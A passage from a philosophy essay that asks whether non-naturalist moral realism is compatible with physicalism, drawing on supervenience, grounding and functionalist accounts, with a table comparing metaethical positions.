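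Moore thought that yellow was simple and unanalysable but still natural, so unanalysability alone wasn't his reason for regarding goodness as non-natural. Polger draws on a suggestion by James Dreier that Moore was distinguishing properties that describe a thing from those that evaluate it.

Polger also argues that physicalists can't require everything, including the relations that connect physical facts with other facts, to have a physical basis. If such a relation must itself depend on physical facts, it must do so through some relation, and we can ask what that relation depends on. The question arises again at every step. The same problem would arise for a theory on which everything depended on five elements, or on minds. Polger concludes that physicalists should say that physical properties determine all the others, without requiring them to determine the relation by which they do so.

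He illustrates the proposal with chess. We can know the state of the game from the positions of the pieces, but only because the rules are already in place, and we couldn't derive the rules from the positions. The rules aren't added to the pieces afterwards either, since a piece that could move one square diagonally would not be a knight. Similarly, part of what makes something a quark may be that it can combine with others to form protons. The connection between quarks and protons would then already be part of the physical world.

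Polger thinks physicalists may accept a connection if their reasons for believing in it are the same as their reasons for believing in the physical things it connects. This condition is easier to meet for protons than for goodness, since physicists have good reason to think that quarks form protons but no need to suppose that delight in a friend's success is good. Polger argues that physicalists can accept some brute connections, and that their objection to Moore should be about the property of goodness itself.

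He is right that an unexplained connection doesn't make a property non-natural. But physicalists accept many properties that aren't part of physics, such as being a chair, and they need to explain why these are acceptable and Moore's goodness isn't. Calling goodness "non-natural" doesn't explain this. If the word simply means "evaluative", it would exclude goodness even if goodness turned out to be a physical property. Horgan's condition gives them a test. Given what chairs are, we can understand why wood arranged in a certain way makes a chair, but Moore's account of goodness doesn't let us understand in the same way why delight is good.

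It is also hard to say what "physical" means. One proposal is that it means whatever isn't mental, but then Moore's goodness would be physical. Another is that it means whatever a complete physics would mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* objects with the example of a vitalist who believes that particles in living things stand in a special, irreducible relation that affects how they move. A complete physics would have to include that relation, so the vitalist would count as a physicalist. Moore's goodness moves nothing, so it presumably wouldn't appear in physics. But a realist who thought that irreducible goodness moved particles would also count as a physicalist, unless physicalists set some independent limit on what physics may include.

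Another suggestion is to require that someone could work out all the other truths by reasoning alone if they knew every physical truth and knew that the world contained nothing beyond what those truths required. Tiehen points out that this may also fail to exclude non-naturalism. If we can know moral principles by rational intuition, as many non-naturalists believe, an ideal reasoner could combine those principles with the physical facts and work out which acts are wrong.

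### Numbers and a necessary God

Moore's principles cause difficulty because they hold in every possible world, and other things cause the same difficulty. If numbers exist outside space and time, they presumably exist in every world, so their existence supervenes on the physical facts as trivially as 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on Sara's T-shirt. The same is true of a God who exists necessarily, so the supervenience definitions of physicalism would allow a physicalist to believe in such a God.

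One remedy is to restrict physicalism to certain subjects. Andrew Melnyk exempts things that, like numbers, exist necessarily and have no causal role. Moore's basic principles are also necessary and cause nothing, so a similar exemption might cover them. That would leave particular moral facts such as the goodness of Rosa's delight, which is contingent because Rosa might never have been born. A non-naturalist could say that this fact depends only on Rosa's physical state and an exempted principle.

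The comparison with arithmetic has some force. In Schwarz's example, the number of pens on a desk is prime. Few people would say that this makes the desk partly nonphysical, even if they believe that numbers exist outside space and time. It is unclear, then, why the goodness of Rosa's delight should make her mind partly nonphysical.

Polger suggests that physicalists may accept numbers if science can't do without them. This gives them a reason to treat numbers differently from morality, since physicists use arithmetic constantly and never use moral principles. But it is only a reason to believe that numbers exist, and doesn't show that they are physical. A physicalist who makes such exceptions could reasonably say that physicalism is only about things with causes and effects. Physicalism would then be compatible with Moore's theory, but it would no longer be a claim about morality as Moore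 understood it.

### Asking for grounds

Many philosophers now define physicalism in terms of grounding instead of supervenience. *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism* credits Jonathan Schaffer with explicitly proposing this in 2009 and Rosen with proposing a similar definition of naturalism in 2010. On Tiehen's formulation, physicalism is true if and only if everything is physical or grounded in physical things.

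Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) sets out a version for consciousness, on which physical facts fully ground the facts about consciousness, possibly by way of chemical and biological facts. It implies that each fact p about consciousness has some collection Δ of physical facts behind it such that:

□(∧Δ → p)

Here ∧Δ joins all the facts in Δ with "and". The same formula can apply to moral facts, but grounding requires more than the formula. Sara's T-shirt, for instance, does not ground the existence of numbers.

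Defining physicalism in terms of grounding improves on using supervenience, but it may not exclude Moore's view. Rosen suggested in 2010 that a follower of Moore could hold that natural facts ground non-natural moral facts. After all, non-naturalists agree that the bank manager's act is wrong in virtue of the betrayal of trust. Jessica Wilson and Melnyk have both questioned whether grounding deals properly with Moore's theory, and Tiehen agrees that the definition fails if non-naturalists can accept such grounding claims.

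Requiring full grounding would count some non-naturalists as physicalists but not others. Some non-naturalists say that the betrayal makes the act wrong only together with a moral law. If that law isn't physical, then physical facts don't fully ground the wrongness, so these non-naturalists don't count as physicalists. Others say that the betrayal is enough by itself. If physical facts fully ground the betrayal, then they also fully ground the act's wrongness, so these non-naturalists do count as physicalists. Both groups believe that wrongness is irreducible and non-natural, so it is hard to see why only one group should count.

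We might also ask what grounds the fact that betrayal grounds wrongness. Karen Bennett has argued that whenever one fact grounds another, the first also grounds the fact that it does so. If she is right, the non-naturalist can say that the betrayal itself grounds the fact that it grounds wrongness.

Shamik Dasgupta appeals instead to the nature of the higher-level thing. A gathering is a conference because of what the people there do and what it is to be a conference. Likewise, the nature of wrongness would have to specify what makes acts wrong. Non-naturalists like Moore deny that it does so in natural terms. A definition of physicalism that required it to do so would therefore exclude their view, but it would also come close to reduction by essence.

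### Moral properties as roles

Functionalism offers physicalists another way to explain supervenience. A lock is anything that keeps a door shut until someone uses the right key or code. It can be made of brass or run on electronics, so being a lock isn't the same property as having any particular physical make-up. But once a working mechanism is in place, nothing more is needed for there to be a lock. Philosophers say the mechanism *realises* the lock.

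On Melnyk's general definition, a type F is functional if it has an associated condition C such that, necessarily, there is an F just in case something of some type G meets C. The thing that meets C realises F. Physicalism is then roughly the claim that everything is either physical or realised by something physical.

Some moral properties fit this pattern fairly well. Suppose being trustworthy is having some state that leads a person to keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. In humans this is presumably a brain state, but in creatures with different bodies it could be a quite different state. A physical duplicate of a trustworthy person, in the same surroundings and with the same physical laws, has a state that plays the same role, so the duplicate must be trustworthy too. This also answers Mackie's question about "because", since the person is trustworthy because of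 a state that does what trustworthiness requires.

According to Jackson and Pettit's *moral functionalism*, we understand words such as "right", "fair" and "cruel" through their roles in a network of everyday moral beliefs. The network connects moral words with one another, with descriptions of acts, and with what people are motivated to do. A functionalist could identify rightness with whichever property plays its role in the network, which would be a reductive view. Alternatively, rightness could be the higher-level property of having some property that plays that role. This second view is non-reductive in that it doesn't identify rightness with any particular physical property. It is still a reduction by essence if the role gives the essence of rightness and we can describe the role without moral words.

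Tiehen thinks that realisation handles Moore's theory better than supervenience does, but whether it does depends on the account of realisation. On one popular account, one property realises another if the second's causal powers are a subset of the first's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a property with no causal powers automatically meets this condition for being realised, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If Moore's goodness has no causal powers, any physical property would realise it.

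Melnyk's definition has a similar weakness if we read it only as a claim about what holds in every possible world. If moral principles are necessary, there is goodness just in case something has one of the natural features on a suitable list. If we treat being on that list as the condition C, goodness counts as functional. To exclude Moore's view, the functionalist must say that meeting the condition is *what it is* to be good.

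Non-naturalists will object that no functional role captures how wrongness bears on what to do. Functionalists can answer that guiding action is part of the role, but they must then describe that part in non-moral terms. If they say that an act is wrong when people would have good reason to condemn it, they still have to explain what a good reason is. Functionalism therefore shows how moral properties could be physical without being identical to particular physical properties, but it doesn't show that wrongness has such a role.

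### Which theories a physicalist can accept

Whether someone can be a physicalist about morality depends on more than whether they accept moral supervenience.

| Position | Accepts moral supervenience? | Can be a physicalist about morality? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive realist | Yes, with metaphysical necessity | Yes, if the base properties are physical or acceptable to physicalists | Wrongness is nothing over and above those properties. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is fundamental is a reductive realist but not a physicalist. |
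| Functionalist realist | Yes, with metaphysical necessity | Yes, if physical things fill the roles | What fills the role guarantees the moral property, and the nature of the property explains why. |
| Non-naturalist with necessary principles | Yes, with metaphysical necessity | Only if supervenience is enough for physicalism | Physical duplicates may match morally, but moral properties are still of their own kind. |
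| Non-naturalist with contingent principles | Only among worlds with the same moral principles | No | A minimal physical duplicate could have different moral facts or none. |
| Expressivist | Yes, as a rule for moral judgments | Yes, if attitudes and plans are physical or acceptable to physicalists | Moral judgments don't describe irreducible moral properties. Quasi-realists have to explain their talk of moral properties in the same spirit. |
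| Error theorist | Trivially, if moral properties are impossible; otherwise it depends on what those properties would be like | Yes | There are no actual moral facts for physicalism to account for. |

An error theorist who thinks that moral properties are possible but absent from our world can treat them much as physicalists treat ghosts. Some other world may contain irreducible wrongness, but a minimal physical duplicate of ours doesn't.

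The table also shows why the dispute between naturalists and non-naturalists can't settle whether physicalism is true. Reductive realists and functionalists still need an account of pain and belief, and so do expressivists, because the attitudes they appeal to are mental states. All three could solve their problems in metaethics and still be unable to explain consciousness in physical terms.

### What a failure of supervenience would refute

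Supervenience is more useful for refuting physicalism than for proving it. Reduction requires supervenience, so one counterexample to a property's supervenience on the physical would refute every reduction of that property to physical properties, including those nobody has proposed yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian McLaughlin calls this strategy "argument by appeal to a false implied supervenience thesis." Chalmers's zombie argument is an example.

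Suppose some minimal physical duplicate of our world has different moral facts. Then physicalism about morality is false, at least as Jackson defines it. What else is false depends on whether anything besides morality differs between the two worlds.

If experiences differ in the duplicate, the moral may fail to supervene on the physical only because the mental does. The burning cat feels no pain there, so the act isn't wrong. This would refute physicalism about consciousness, but the moral could still supervene on the natural, and badness could still be the same property as pain.

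Suppose two metaphysically possible worlds differ morally but match in every other respect, including every experience. Then moral supervenience does not hold with metaphysical necessity. Reductive realism and functionalism about the moral facts in question would be false, and so would any theory on which those facts follow from metaphysically necessary principles. Realists could still say that the moral principles are contingent. This would not refute physicalism about the mind, because everyone's mental life is the same in both worlds.

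A committed physicalist could turn this argument against physicalism about morality into an argument for error theory. If moral facts would have to vary independently of everything physical, and everything is physical or depends on the physical, then perhaps there are no moral facts. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is surer that some acts are wrong or that physicalism is true.

Barbara Montero has questioned whether even physicalism requires supervenience on the physical. In one imagined world with our physics, the chemical or biological properties are fundamental and only contingently connected with the physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* notes that this doesn't look like traditional dualism, because minds there need nothing beyond that world's physics, chemistry and biology. One can reply that physicalism is still false there,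 or that "physical" should also cover chemistry and biology. On the second reply, two worlds that differed morally because their biology differed would not be physical duplicates, so the moral difference would be no evidence against physicalism.
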